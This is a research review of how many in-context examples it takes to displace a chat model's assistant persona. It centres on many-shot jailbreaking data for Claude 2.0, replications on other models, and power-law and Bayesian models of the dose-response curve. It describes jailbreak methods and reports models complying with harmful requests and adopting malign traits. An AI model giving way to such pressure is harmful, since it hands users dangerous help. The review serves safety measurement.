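# How much in-context pressure it takes to displace a language model's trained assistant persona

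## What is being displaced, and how are pressure and response measured?

A chat model is a language model whose developer has trained it to answer as one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. Text in the prompt can make the model answer as a different character, or help with a request it would normally refuse, and researchers have begun to measure how much text that takes. This matters for safety because any user can write a long prompt, and because some ordinary conversations cause the same change without anyone intending it.

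### From text predictor to assistant

A chat model starts out as a text predictor. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, such as a speech or a quarrel on a web forum, in the voice of whoever speaks next. To do this well, it needs some representation of the speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the base model to an author who must model the psychology of every character in a story, and calls these characters personas.

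Researchers use the word "persona" loosely, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it more narrowly as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally to an employer and casually to a friend and still have one persona, provided their values stay the same. Under this definition, persona and situation together predict behaviour, so a single odd answer in an odd situation is weak evidence that the persona has changed.

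A prompt alone can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 method in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the most probable continuation was a helpful reply. Since text in the prompt can create an assistant of this kind, it is less surprising that other text can undo one.

Developers now also post-train models by fine-tuning them on example conversations and using reinforcement learning to reward helpful answers and penalise harmful ones. Post-training changes the weights, so the assistant appears without any examples in the prompt. The Assistant persona is the character that answers by default after this training.

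There is decent evidence that post-training builds this character from material the model already has. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits can transfer to the assistant, although the stories contained no direct evidence about the assistant's character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a direction in the model's internal activations that separates the default assistant from other roles. They found that this direction already exists in base models, where it promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches, and they conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant persona. The persona account is a good working picture, but Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

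Unlike post-training, a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The weights define a fixed function from text to probabilities for the next token, so different text can produce different behaviour. In-context learning is a change in behaviour produced this way, and it lasts only while the text that caused it stays in the context window, which is the text the model can process at once. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) describe this process as updating the odds of each persona, where training sets the starting odds and the examples in the prompt are evidence that shifts them.

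### Dose and half-dose

The dose is the amount of in-context pressure, and its unit depends on the kind of pressure. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) introduced an attack in which the prompt contains dozens to hundreds of invented exchanges where an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by the request under test. Each exchange is one shot, and shots are easy to count. In a conversation that escalates by small steps, the unit is the turn, though some turns may escalate much more than others. The strength of a persona instruction has no natural unit, but an experimenter can rank instructions by strength or compare using one with using none. These measures can't be converted into one another. Counting tokens would put them all on one scale, but it would treat a page of idle talk as equal to a page of harmful examples.

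The response is the measured departure from the assistant persona, and the half-dose is the dose at which half of the answers depart from it. The idea comes from pharmacology, where the ED50 is the dose that produces half of an effect. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* distinguishes a relative ED50, where the response is halfway between the lower and upper limits of the curve, from an absolute ED50, where it reaches 0.5 on the probability scale from 0 to 1. The absolute version usually suits yes-or-no responses better, and this report uses it. If harmful answers rise from 0% to 30% and then level off, the relative half-dose is the dose at which they reach 15%, but there is no absolute half-dose because they never reach 50%.

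Pharmacology also distinguishes potency (how little of a drug gives a response of a stated size) from efficacy (how large the response can get). *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice*, a primer for eye doctors, warns that people often confuse the two. The same confusion could arise with prompts. One kind of prompt might shift a few answers after five examples but never shift the rest, while another might need a hundred examples but then shift nearly all of them. Which one is "stronger" depends on the response level chosen for the comparison.

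Experiments on persona displacement need a control group, because a model's output can change even without added pressure. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed the model gpt-4o-mini its own output for 30 steps, injected some text partway, and checked whether the run ended in a different cluster of texts from an otherwise identical run without the injection. About 40 tokens, roughly two sentences, were enough to make half of the runs end differently. But two runs without an injection already ended differently about 35% of the time, because the model picks its words partly at random. After subtracting that baseline, the largest effect was about 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens, so no dose up to that size reached half. This single-author preprint measured clusters of text and did not test personas, so its numbers do not transfer to them.

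The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. Examples differ in content, unlike milligrams of a drug. Kaplanski found that at equal length (1,500 to 3,000 tokens), 54–58% of runs ended outside their original cluster with one repeated passage, compared with 74–79% with a mixture of passages. Order also matters, since Lu and colleagues found that a model's position relative to its assistant persona depends mostly on the latest user message. Anil and colleagues shuffled their examples so that no single arrangement would drive the result, but they did not measure the effect of order.

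The main difference between a prompt and a drug dose is that a prompt acts through its meaning. A drug acts on a receptor regardless of how the patient interprets it, but a sentence elsewhere in the context can change what the same text implies. Marks and colleagues discuss a case from fine-tuning. Training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly malicious, but the same code has no such effect if the user's message in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code. That experiment changed the weights, so it is only an analogy for prompts, but it illustrates why a count of examples can't fully describe a dose.

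In a drug trial, the "half" in a half-dose means half of the patients. For a single model, it means half of the answers, pooled over many requests and random samples. A 50% rate could mean that each request succeeds about half the time, or that half of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, and these two cases would require different precautions.

### Two ways to score the response

The simpler measure is the share of the model's answers that a classifier or a second language model labels as harmful. The labels are good but imperfect. The judge that Lu and colleagues used agreed with a human evaluator on 91.6% of 200 samples. The result also depends on what the scorer is designed to detect. When Lu and colleagues pushed models' activations towards the assistant, the models mostly still engaged with harmful questions but redirected their answers to something harmless. A scorer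 that only detects refusals would count such an answer as a success for the attacker, while a scorer of harmfulness would not.

The other measure dispenses with sampling. The experimenter writes down a harmful answer in advance and computes the probability that the model assigns to it after the examples and the request. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

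NLL = −log P(stated answer | examples, request)

Anil and colleagues average this quantity over many draws of examples, requests and answers. A lower NLL means a more likely harmful answer. They chose it because it registers change while successes are still too rare to see, and a few invented values make the reason plain:

| Probability of the harmful answer | NLL | Expected count in 100 samples |
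|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 50 |

Between the top two rows, the harmful answer becomes a thousand times more likely and its NLL halves. An experimenter who draws 100 samples in each case would probably see no harmful answer in either, since the chance of seeing none is about 90% even at 1 in 1,000. The sampled rate would therefore miss a change that is clear in the NLL.

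The NLL covers only one wording of an answer, so a model that gives that wording a tiny probability may still give the same help in other words. It also adds up over all the tokens, so values for paragraph-length answers run into the hundreds, and only their change with dose is informative. Averaging the NLL over requests can hide large differences in the rate of harmful answers. If nine of ten requests have a harmful answer at probability 1 in 2 and the tenth has one at 1 in a million, the mean NLL is 2.0 and the expected rate is 45%. If all ten stand at 13.5%, the mean NLL is the same, but the expected rate is 13.5%. The measure also requires access to the model's probabilities, which not every developer grants. Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models for this reason.

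Most of these problems don't arise when questions have one-word answers. Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether they would say a given statement, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. But a one-word answer to a questionnaire is quite different from harmful behavior.

### Compliance, character and identity

"Departure from the assistant persona" covers at least three things that studies often merge. A model may comply with a single request it would normally refuse, show a different character with other traits and values, or stop identifying as the assistant. The test sets of Anil and colleagues mix the first two. One set measures compliance with requests for help with things like weapons and disinformation. Another contains yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and a third contains harmless questions that the altered model answers with insults. These last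 two sets contain nothing to refuse, so they measure something closer to character. None of the three sets tests whether the model still identifies as the assistant.

A model can comply with a harmful request without any change of character. Marks and colleagues discuss near-gibberish strings, found by automated search, that make models do this. They think the model is still enacting the assistant but doing it badly, as a drunk author might write a character badly. This interpretation also spares their theory a case it would otherwise struggle to explain, and behaviour alone cannot show whether it is right.

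A change of character need not make a model harmful. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen 3 32B harmful questions while it played various roles. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant in the model's activations, but the demon role produced more harmful answers. A shift in questionnaire answers also does not always mean that the model has taken on a new character. Bigelow and colleagues obtained similar curves on a task with no persona, in which examples taught the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

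Identity has to be measured with separate questions, such as "What is your name?". Lu and colleagues distinguished full role-play, in which the model takes on the role and never mentions being an AI, from partial role-play, in which it shows some of the role's attributes but still calls itself an AI. Models told to be lawyers typically role-played partially, offering legal advice while saying they were language models. An assistant can also slip into speaking as a human while otherwise staying in character. Marks and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, writes of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and that a Claude model in charge of a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. A claim to be human is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the assistant persona has been displaced.

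### What a deep basin could mean

In dynamical systems, a basin is the set of states from which a system settles into the same end-state. By analogy, the basin of the assistant persona is the range of contexts in which a model stays in that persona or returns to it. Kaplanski uses the same vocabulary but cautions that it describes where outputs end up and proves nothing about the model's inner workings. A deep basin takes a lot of pressure to leave, but "deep" can mean at least three things, and a model's basin can be deep in one sense and shallow in another.

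Starting resistance is how unlikely a model is to depart from its persona without any pressure. When Lu and colleagues asked three models harmful questions without any persona instruction, between 0.5% and 4.5% of the answers were harmful. Safety tests made up of single questions measure this resistance.

The half-dose is a different quantity, and Bigelow and colleagues give a formula that shows why. In their model the target persona overtakes the default when the number of examples reaches

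half-dose = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

where b is the logarithm of the starting odds, γ is the weight of the evidence from the examples, and α expresses how quickly further examples lose force. They fitted it to small models and yes-or-no questions, but the logic is general. Take two imaginary models, both with α at 0.5. One starts at odds of 1 to a million (b = −13.8) and has γ = 2; its half-dose is about 48 examples. The other starts at 1 to a thousand (b = −6.9), looks far weaker on a test without examples, and has γ = 0.5. Its half-dose is about 190.

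The last measure is return, meaning whether the assistant persona comes back once the pressure stops. In a chat, the pressure never fully stops because the earlier text stays in the context window, so a test of return has to add neutral turns and check whether the persona comes back. In Kaplanski's loops, the result depended on how much history was kept. With the full history, about half of the runs that received 400 tokens of injected text had left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end. This fell to 36% when the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, so that the injected text dropped out after 10 to 15 steps. If an assistant persona comes back only after the examples have left the context, the recovery is due to the memory limit and would be lost with a longer context window.

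## How does the response grow with the number of examples?

Most of the detailed data on how the response grows with the number of examples come from Anil and colleagues. They worked mainly with Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, so their figures are a poor guide to how a current product would behave. The shape of their curves has held up better, since other researchers have found similar curves in other models.

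### How Anil and colleagues ran the experiment

Anil and colleagues generated their example exchanges with a "helpful-only" model, which was tuned to follow instructions but not trained to be harmless. They sent the shuffled exchanges and the final request to the model under test as a single query. This required an API at the time, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented assistant turns.

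They used three sets of questions:

- **Malicious requests.** The helpful-only model wrote about 2,500 questions in each of four categories of misuse, and the researchers reviewed 200 per category by hand.
- **Malign personality questions.** These are yes-or-no questions from a public collection, with 2,000 for each of five traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, a drive to acquire resources, and the belief that the end justifies the means.
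- **Opportunities to insult.** People had written these 568 harmless questions, on subjects like guitars and Cantonese opera. The helpful-only model supplied an abusive answer to each.

The researchers gave Claude 2.0 about a dozen labelled examples and had it sort replies to the malicious requests into refusals and potentially harmful answers. It was right on about 98% of 2,000 replies they had labelled by hand. They also used Claude 2.0 to detect insults. For the personality questions they compared five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Llama 2 could take only 4,096 tokens of context, which limited its number of shots.

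For each final question, the researchers built a prompt with the maximum number of examples and made the shorter prompts by cutting examples from the beginning. The final question and the examples just before it therefore stayed the same as the number of examples grew, so a higher rate at 64 shots than at 32 can't come from an easier batch of questions. In most of the experiments, the examples came from the same pool as the final question, so those curves show the effect of adding well-matched examples.

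### Harmful answers from Claude 2.0

On the malicious requests, Anil and colleagues obtained the following percentages of harmful answers:

| Shots | Discrimination | Deceptive | Illegal or regulated goods | Violent or hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.95 | 5.86 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 32 | 8.20 | 18.36 | 11.72 | 3.91 |
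| 64 | 33.20 | 36.72 | 31.25 | 13.67 |
| 128 | 64.45 | 51.17 | 39.84 | 28.91 |
| 205 | 67.58 | 72.66 | 57.42 | 39.06 |

Up to 8 shots there is practically no effect. All of these percentages are multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 answers per cell, although the paper's text gives 512 data points per category. With 256 answers, 0.39% is a single answer. A classifier that is wrong about 2% of the time could produce everything in the first four rows.

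The rates then climb quickly. For deceptive requests, the rate rises from about 1% at 8 shots to 18% at 32 and 51% at 128. A safety test that stopped at 8 examples would have shown almost no failures in Claude 2.0, and one that stopped at 32 would have missed most of the increase.

The end of the rise is harder to locate. With 256 answers, a measured rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Discrimination rose by only 3 points between 128 and 205 shots, so the data can't show whether it was levelling off or still climbing. The other three categories rose by 10 to 21 points over the same interval. Anil and colleagues report no plateau on this set in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. If the 205-shot prompts are that long, each shot takes about 340 tokens.

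### Half-doses

The half-dose can be estimated from the table by interpolation. Because the shot counts mostly double from row to row, it makes sense to interpolate on a scale of doublings (the base-2 logarithm of the number of shots) instead of on the raw count. For discrimination, the rate is 33.20% at 64 shots and 64.45% at 128, so 50% lies 54% of the way up. Going 54% of one doubling beyond 64 gives 64 × 2^0.54, or about 93 shots. The same calculation works for any other response level, such as 10%:

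| Category | Shots for 10% harmful answers | Shots for 50% (half-dose) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 34 | 93 |
| Deceptive | 20 | 121 |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 29 | 168 |
| Violent or hateful | 49 | not reached by 205 |

These estimates are rough. If the true rate for deceptive requests at 128 shots were 6 points higher or lower than the measured one, the half-dose would be about 100 or 140 shots. The gap between deception and discrimination could therefore be partly noise. The gap between discrimination and illegal goods is less likely to be noise, since their rates at 128 shots are 64% and 40%.

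The order in which the categories reach a given response level depends on the level chosen. Deceptive requests reach 10% first, but discrimination reaches 50% first because its curve starts later and rises more steeply. Pharmacologists face the same problem when they rank drugs by strength, and here it affects the ranking of prompts within one model and one type of prompt.

Insults took far fewer examples. Anil and colleagues report that Claude 2.0 gave insulting answers more than 50% of the time at around 8 shots, although it took 256 to pass 90%. Claude 2.0's half-doses therefore range from about 8 to more than 205, a factor of at least 25, so a single half-dose for the model is meaningless unless the behavior is specified. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason for the gap. Safety training probably focuses more on preventing dangerous help than on preventing rudeness, but the gap could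 also arise because abuse is a simple pattern to copy.

Around 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the malign answer to the personality questions close to 100% of the time. A half-dose means something different for these questions than for the malicious requests. In the versions of the question sets that Bigelow and colleagues used, "Yes" is the malign answer to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so a model that answered at random would score 50%. A 50% score can therefore mean that the examples have merely erased the model's usual preference, whereas on the malicious requests it means that the model wrote harmful answers to half of them. For personality questions, near-total adoption of the malign answers is more informative than the half-dose.

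### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of their prepared harmful answers follows a power law:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. K is the floor, the value that the NLL approaches as the number of shots grows without limit. C is the distance between the NLL at one shot and that floor, so it sets the starting height of the curve. The exponent α determines how fast additional shots close the distance. (It is a different quantity from the α in the half-dose formula of Bigelow and colleagues.)

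If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL = log C − α·log n

This is the equation of a straight line, with log n on the horizontal axis and log NLL on the vertical one. Its intercept, the height at one shot, is log C, and its slope is −α. Multiplying the number of shots by a fixed factor therefore always divides the NLL by a fixed factor. If α is 0.5, for example, four times as many shots halve the NLL, whether the increase is from 1 to 4 or from 64 to 256. Each halving takes more extra examples than the one before, with 3 needed for the first of these increases and 192 for the second. If K is above zero, the curve bends away from the line and flattens out at the floor.

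An invented case with C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0 shows what this does to the probability of a one-word answer:

| Shots | NLL | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

The NLL falls by the same factor at every step, but the probability barely moves at first and then climbs quickly. Harmful answers can therefore seem to appear suddenly after a few dozen examples even when the NLL is falling regularly, so a jump in sampled rates is not evidence of an abrupt change inside the model.

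The half-dose follows from the formula as well. A probability of one half corresponds to an NLL of ln 2, or about 0.69, and solving for n gives

half-dose = (C / (0.69 − K))^(1/α)

In the invented case, this comes to about 208 shots. Raising the floor K from zero to 0.3 would increase it to about 650, and with a floor above 0.69 no number of examples would be enough. Keeping K at zero but changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0.4 would increase it to about 790. Small errors in the fitted values can therefore produce large errors in a predicted half-dose. This matters because Anil and colleagues present the law partly as a way to forecast how long a prompt must be.

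The conversion is safe only for short answers with one possible wording. On the malicious requests, the NLL of the prepared answers stays in the hundreds even at doses where a large share of the sampled answers is harmful. For these requests, the law describes a trend but can't be used to calculate the percentages in the table. The fitted exponents are similar across the four categories, yet violent and hateful requests still drew harmful answers less than 50% of the time at more than twice the half-dose for discrimination.

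The evidence for a power law is fairly good for the personality questions, because the plotted NLL covers several orders of magnitude and the points fall on a straight line once there are enough shots. It is weaker for the malicious requests, because the plot runs only from about 400 to 560, a factor of 1.4, and many smooth curves look straight over such a narrow range. Anil and colleagues gave no error bars, explaining that they preferred to show one trend on many datasets over measuring a single dataset precisely.

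The plain formula also fails at zero shots, where it gives an infinite NLL. Anil and colleagues tried a "bounded" power law that avoids this:

NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

In this version, the NLL starts at C + K and stays nearly flat until the number of shots approaches n_c, then falls much as it does under the plain law. It fit the results on the psychopathy questions well, even with few shots, in a series of older models of different sizes. But it has one more adjustable parameter than the plain law, and according to the paper, this alone could explain the better fit.

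### Repeats on another benchmark and other models

Some members of the same team ran a first check with separate code, using the 200 standard behaviors from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful behaviors for comparing attacks. At 128 shots, Claude 2.0 produced the harmful behavior 31% of the time. The best earlier method that HarmBench had tested on this model reached 2%. GPT-4 scored the responses this time, and its scores agreed with HarmBench's own labels on 91% of a large sample.

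The 31% is near the bottom of the range in the main experiment, where success rates for the four categories were between 29% and 64% at the same dose. It puts the half-dose on this benchmark above 128 shots. Anil and colleagues think the 31% is an underestimate, because the types of harm with the lowest success rates also had the fewest examples in the prompts. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The comparison with 2% is also between a very long prompt and methods built for short ones, so it mainly shows how much the short-prompt tests of the time had missed.

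*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) replicated the result on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer, openly available small chat model from Meta. Panickssery also co-wrote the original study, so the replication is not fully independent. They gave the model between 0 and 48 shots in steps of two, with 100 final questions for each dataset. The NLL of the harmful answers again followed a power law. At 4 shots the model still replied appropriately 94% of the time on one of the harmful sets, but at 48 shots, the most that would reliably fit in the context window, it had become highly susceptible to jailbreaking.

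The slopes in this replication look surprisingly small. On the insults, each doubling of the shots lowered the NLL by only 1% to 3%, depending on which base of logarithm Ackerman and Panickssery used. A small slope can still mean a large effect, because they averaged the NLL over the tokens of an answer, and small changes per token add up over a long answer. If the average for a 100-token answer falls from 1.5 to 1.4, the total falls from 150 to 140 and the answer becomes about 22,000 times more likely. Anil and colleagues added up the NLL instead of averaging it. Dividing every NLL by the same length changes the intercept but not the exponent, so the two studies' exponents can be compared, at least roughly, but their intercepts can't.

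In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether other formulas would fit just as well. They took seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and filled the context window with examples from six datasets: two of reasoning problems, three of personality questions and one of harmful requests based on HarmBench. Many of the models degraded near the end of their context window, so the researchers discarded the last 10%. They fitted four curves to the probability of the expected answer: the power law, its bounded version, an S-shaped logistic curve, and a formula derived from Bayes' theorem.

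All four formulas fit about equally well. Their average errors were between 16% and 17% of the mean probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Errors varied far more between models than between formulas, with about 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29% for Gemma 2B. So the power law is a reasonable summary of how the response grows, but these data don't show that it is better than the other three formulas.

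A formula that fits known points can still forecast badly. Arora and colleagues tested this on small models trained from scratch on artificial data. They fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula had an error of 5%, the power law 6%, the logistic curve 8% and the bounded power law 11%. The bounded law's extra parameter helped it fit the full data slightly better than the plain law, but made its forecasts worse. The artificial task involved no assistant and no refusals, so it is only weak evidence about forecasts for real chat models. Still, it suggests caution about using a test with ten shots to predict a half-dose at hundreds.

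Bigelow and colleagues repeated the personality experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured the probability of the malign answer instead of its NLL. As examples were added, the probability followed an S-shaped curve, changing slowly at first, then quickly, usually around one half, and finally levelling off. Their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out data. But the held-out data differed from the fitted data in how strongly the researchers had pushed the model's internal activations towards the persona, not in prompt length, so the result doesn't show that the formula can predict the effect of more examples than it was fitted to. They also chose datasets on which they expected the probability to come close to 100% within 128 examples, so their curves can't show how often full displacement happens, only what it looks like when it does.

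### Measurements on newer models

Few published shot-by-shot measurements cover models from 2025 and 2026, and there appears to be no public equivalent of the Claude 2.0 table for a current frontier model. Most of the replications used small open models from 2024, whose probabilities researchers can read directly.

The closest recent work, *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, measures a different response, one closer to a change of character than to compliance with a request. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues filled prompts with examples of one narrow kind of bad answer, then asked harmless questions on unrelated subjects. Models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families gave misaligned answers to these questions too.

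An earlier abstract of *Emergent Misalignment Via In-context Learning* reports that, across three datasets and three frontier models, between 2% and 17% of answers were misaligned with 64 examples, and up to 58% with 256. If the combination that reached 58% was within the 2–17% range at 64 examples, interpolation puts its half-dose at about 200. That is the worst case, and other combinations may not have reached 50% at all. Still, it is of the same order as the half-doses of Claude 2.0 on malicious requests, in models that are two years newer. The responses differ, so this doesn't show that resistance has not improved, but it does show that long runs of examples still had a large effect on frontier models in 2025.

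The shot count in these experiments also combines two kinds of pressure. Each additional example adds harmful text and extends a run of exchanges that ends with an empty slot for the assistant's reply, which invites the model to continue the pattern. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that earlier prompts of this kind changed both at once. So a half-dose of 100 shots doesn't mean that the same amount of harmful text would have the same effect in, say, a document the model has been asked to summarise.

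## Why does the curve have this shape?

Several formulas fit the measured curves about equally well, so a good fit is little evidence of what causes the shape. A stricter test is to assume a way the model uses its examples, derive the curve that would result, and compare it with the data. The cause matters in practice because the candidate explanations give different estimates of how many more examples a more resistant model could withstand.

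### Averaging over the examples

Anil and colleagues derive a power law from a toy model of attention. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to a later one by taking a weighted average over them. Their example prompt pairs things with their colours (banana with yellow, grass with green) and ends with "sky" and an arrow. In the toy model, the early layers collect the content of each pair onto its last token, such as "yellow". A single attention head in the middle averages over these last tokens with equal weights and writes the result onto the final arrow. The remaining layers combine that average with the final question, "sky", to produce an answer.

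If v₁ to vₙ are the contributions of the n examples, the head's output is their mean, hₙ. With more examples, hₙ settles towards v, the mean over all possible examples. The probability of a harmful answer is some smooth function of hₙ, so a Taylor expansion can approximate it near v from the function's value, slope and curvature there. The slope term averages out to zero, because hₙ lies above v as often as below it. The curvature term multiplies the squared distance between hₙ and v, and the average squared distance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does for any mean of independent samples. This leaves

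expected probability ≈ limit + c/n

where c depends on the curvature and on how much the examples vary. In an invented case with a limit of 90% and c = −0.4, the probability is 80% at 4 shots, 87.5% at 16 and 89.4% at 64. As long as the limit is above zero, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) approaches its floor at the same rate, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

Attention weights are another source of 1/n in the model. They always add up to 1, and some of the weight goes to the marker at the start of the text, so the marker's share shrinks as examples are added. If the marker receives as much weight as ten examples, its share is 50% at 10 shots, 10% at 90 and 1% at 990.

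The derivation assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one pool, that the head attends to all of them equally, and that they affect the answer only through this head. It also assumes that n is large, since the approximation works only close to the limit. Anil and colleagues present the model as a simplification of findings on prompts with around ten examples, and leave testing it to others.

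The paper's own data allow a rough test of the toy model. If the harmful answers of Claude 2.0 were already following limit + c/n at 64 shots, the rise from 128 to 205 shots would be about 38% as large as the rise from 64 to 128. It was 149% as large for deceptive requests, 205% for illegal goods, 67% for violent requests and 10% for discrimination. The small exponent is also a problem. On the malicious requests, the NLL fell by a factor of at most 1.4 between 1 and 64 shots, which means an exponent below 0.1 if the floor is zero. A high floor would allow a larger exponent, but then the floor would make up most of the NLL. The toy model shows that attention can produce a power law, but it probably doesn't describe these curves at the shot counts tested.

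Arora and colleagues reject the toy model for a different reason. Formulas that level off at both zero and very many examples fit real models somewhat better, and they argue that the toy model levels off only at very many. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the start marker's share of attention stays finite at zero examples. That share is 1/(1 + n/w), where n is the number of examples and w is the marker's weight measured in examples. This is exactly the form of the bounded power law with an exponent of 1.

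### Examples as evidence

Arora and colleagues start from Bayes' theorem instead. They treat the model as a learner that has a set of possible tasks, each with a prior probability, and that revises these probabilities after every example. Two tasks are enough to show how it works: answering as the assistant, and answering as the character in the examples (the target). Suppose the target task gives each example the probability P₊ and the assistant task gives it P₋. By Bayes' theorem, each example multiplies the odds in favour of the target by P₊/P₋, so

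odds after n examples = prior odds × (P₊/P₋)^n

The probability that the next answer matches the examples is then an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the current probabilities of the two tasks. If ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors, writing this out gives the Bayesian law:

p(n) = (ρ₊·P₊^(n+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(n+1)) / (ρ₊·P₊^n + ρ₋·P₋^n)

The derivation assumes that the examples are independent once the task is known, that they are equally informative, and that they affect the answer only by changing the probabilities of the tasks.

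Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 999 and each example multiplies them by 1.5. The odds become even when 1.5^n reaches 999, so n = ln 999 / ln 1.5, or about 17. If the prior is a thousand times smaller, it takes about 34:

| Shots | Probability of the target task, prior 1 in 1,000 | Probability of the target task, prior 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.006% |
| 17 | 50% | 0.1% |
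| 20 | 77% | 0.3% |
| 27 | 98% | 5% |
| 34 | 99.9% | 49% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 92% |

The two columns show the same S-shaped curve, shifted by 17 shots. The curve is flat at first because multiplying a tiny probability by 1.5 leaves it tiny, and it flattens again near the top because there is little probability left to gain.

A multiplier of 1.5 is surprisingly low for behavior that the assistant almost never shows. If the assistant would comply with a harmful request once in 1,000 times and the target character would comply 900 times, a single compliant example should multiply the odds of the target character by 900. If those odds started at 1 to 999, an ideal learner would put them close to even after one example and be nearly certain after two. Claude 2.0 needed around a hundred examples for some requests. Arora and colleagues account for this gap by multiplying n by an efficiency coefficient,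 which they fit to the data. In the hypothetical case above, the coefficient would have to be about 0.06, as if the model used only 6% of the evidence in each example. They introduced it because examples contain many tokens and differ in how informative they are, but Bayes' theorem doesn't determine its value.

### Does extra resistance add examples or multiply them?

The Bayesian law and the power law disagree about what happens when harmful behavior becomes less likely at the outset. In the Bayesian law, a prior that is a thousand times smaller adds a fixed number of examples, 17 in the case above, however many the model could already withstand. In the power law with a floor of zero, the half-dose is (C/0.69)^(1/α), so a higher intercept multiplies the number of examples. With α at 0.5, doubling C quadruples it. The table compares the two laws, taking the starting probability as the prior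 in the Bayesian law and as the probability at one shot in the power law:

| Starting probability | Half-dose, Bayesian law (odds × 1.5 per shot) | Half-dose, power law (α = 0.5, floor of zero) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 34 | 397 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 51 | 894 |

Changing the invented parameters would change the absolute numbers but not the pattern. If the Bayesian law holds, a developer who makes harmful answers rarer without changing how the model learns from examples raises the half-dose by the same small amount each time. If the power law holds with an exponent below 1, each further step raises it by more than the last. Under either law, the half-dose stays finite as long as the NLL can fall below 0.69, so a long enough context window can eventually hold the examples needed to reach it.

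### A theorem about prompt length

The logic of the Bayesian law also underlies a mathematical proof by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They describe a model's unprompted output as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, and assume a score for every sentence, from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good. If w is the starting weight of the ill-behaved component, their theorem guarantees that a misaligning prompt exists with a length of

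(1/β) × (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences

After this prompt, the expected score of the next sentence is at most ε above the ceiling assumed for the ill-behaved component. β is the minimum evidence that each further sentence provides on average when the ill-behaved component generates the prompt. Because w appears inside a logarithm in the theorem, making bad behavior a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed 6.9/β sentences to the prompt, which agrees with the Bayesian law.

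Any distribution can be split into two components, and the theorem's requirement that w be above zero is mild. Its other assumptions are much stronger. The ill-behaved component must keep behaving badly after every possible prompt, and β must not shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. A model could violate this last condition if its well-behaved component began to give bad examples a high probability, for instance as quoted material to be followed by a refusal. Further examples would then be about equally likely under both components and would provide almost no evidence for either. Wolf and colleagues note that the relation between w and prompt length can change if β decays.

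The theorem also applies only to the next sentence. It gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest effective prompt, but a prompt shorter than that limit may also work, so the theorem can't be used to show that a model is safe below a given prompt length.

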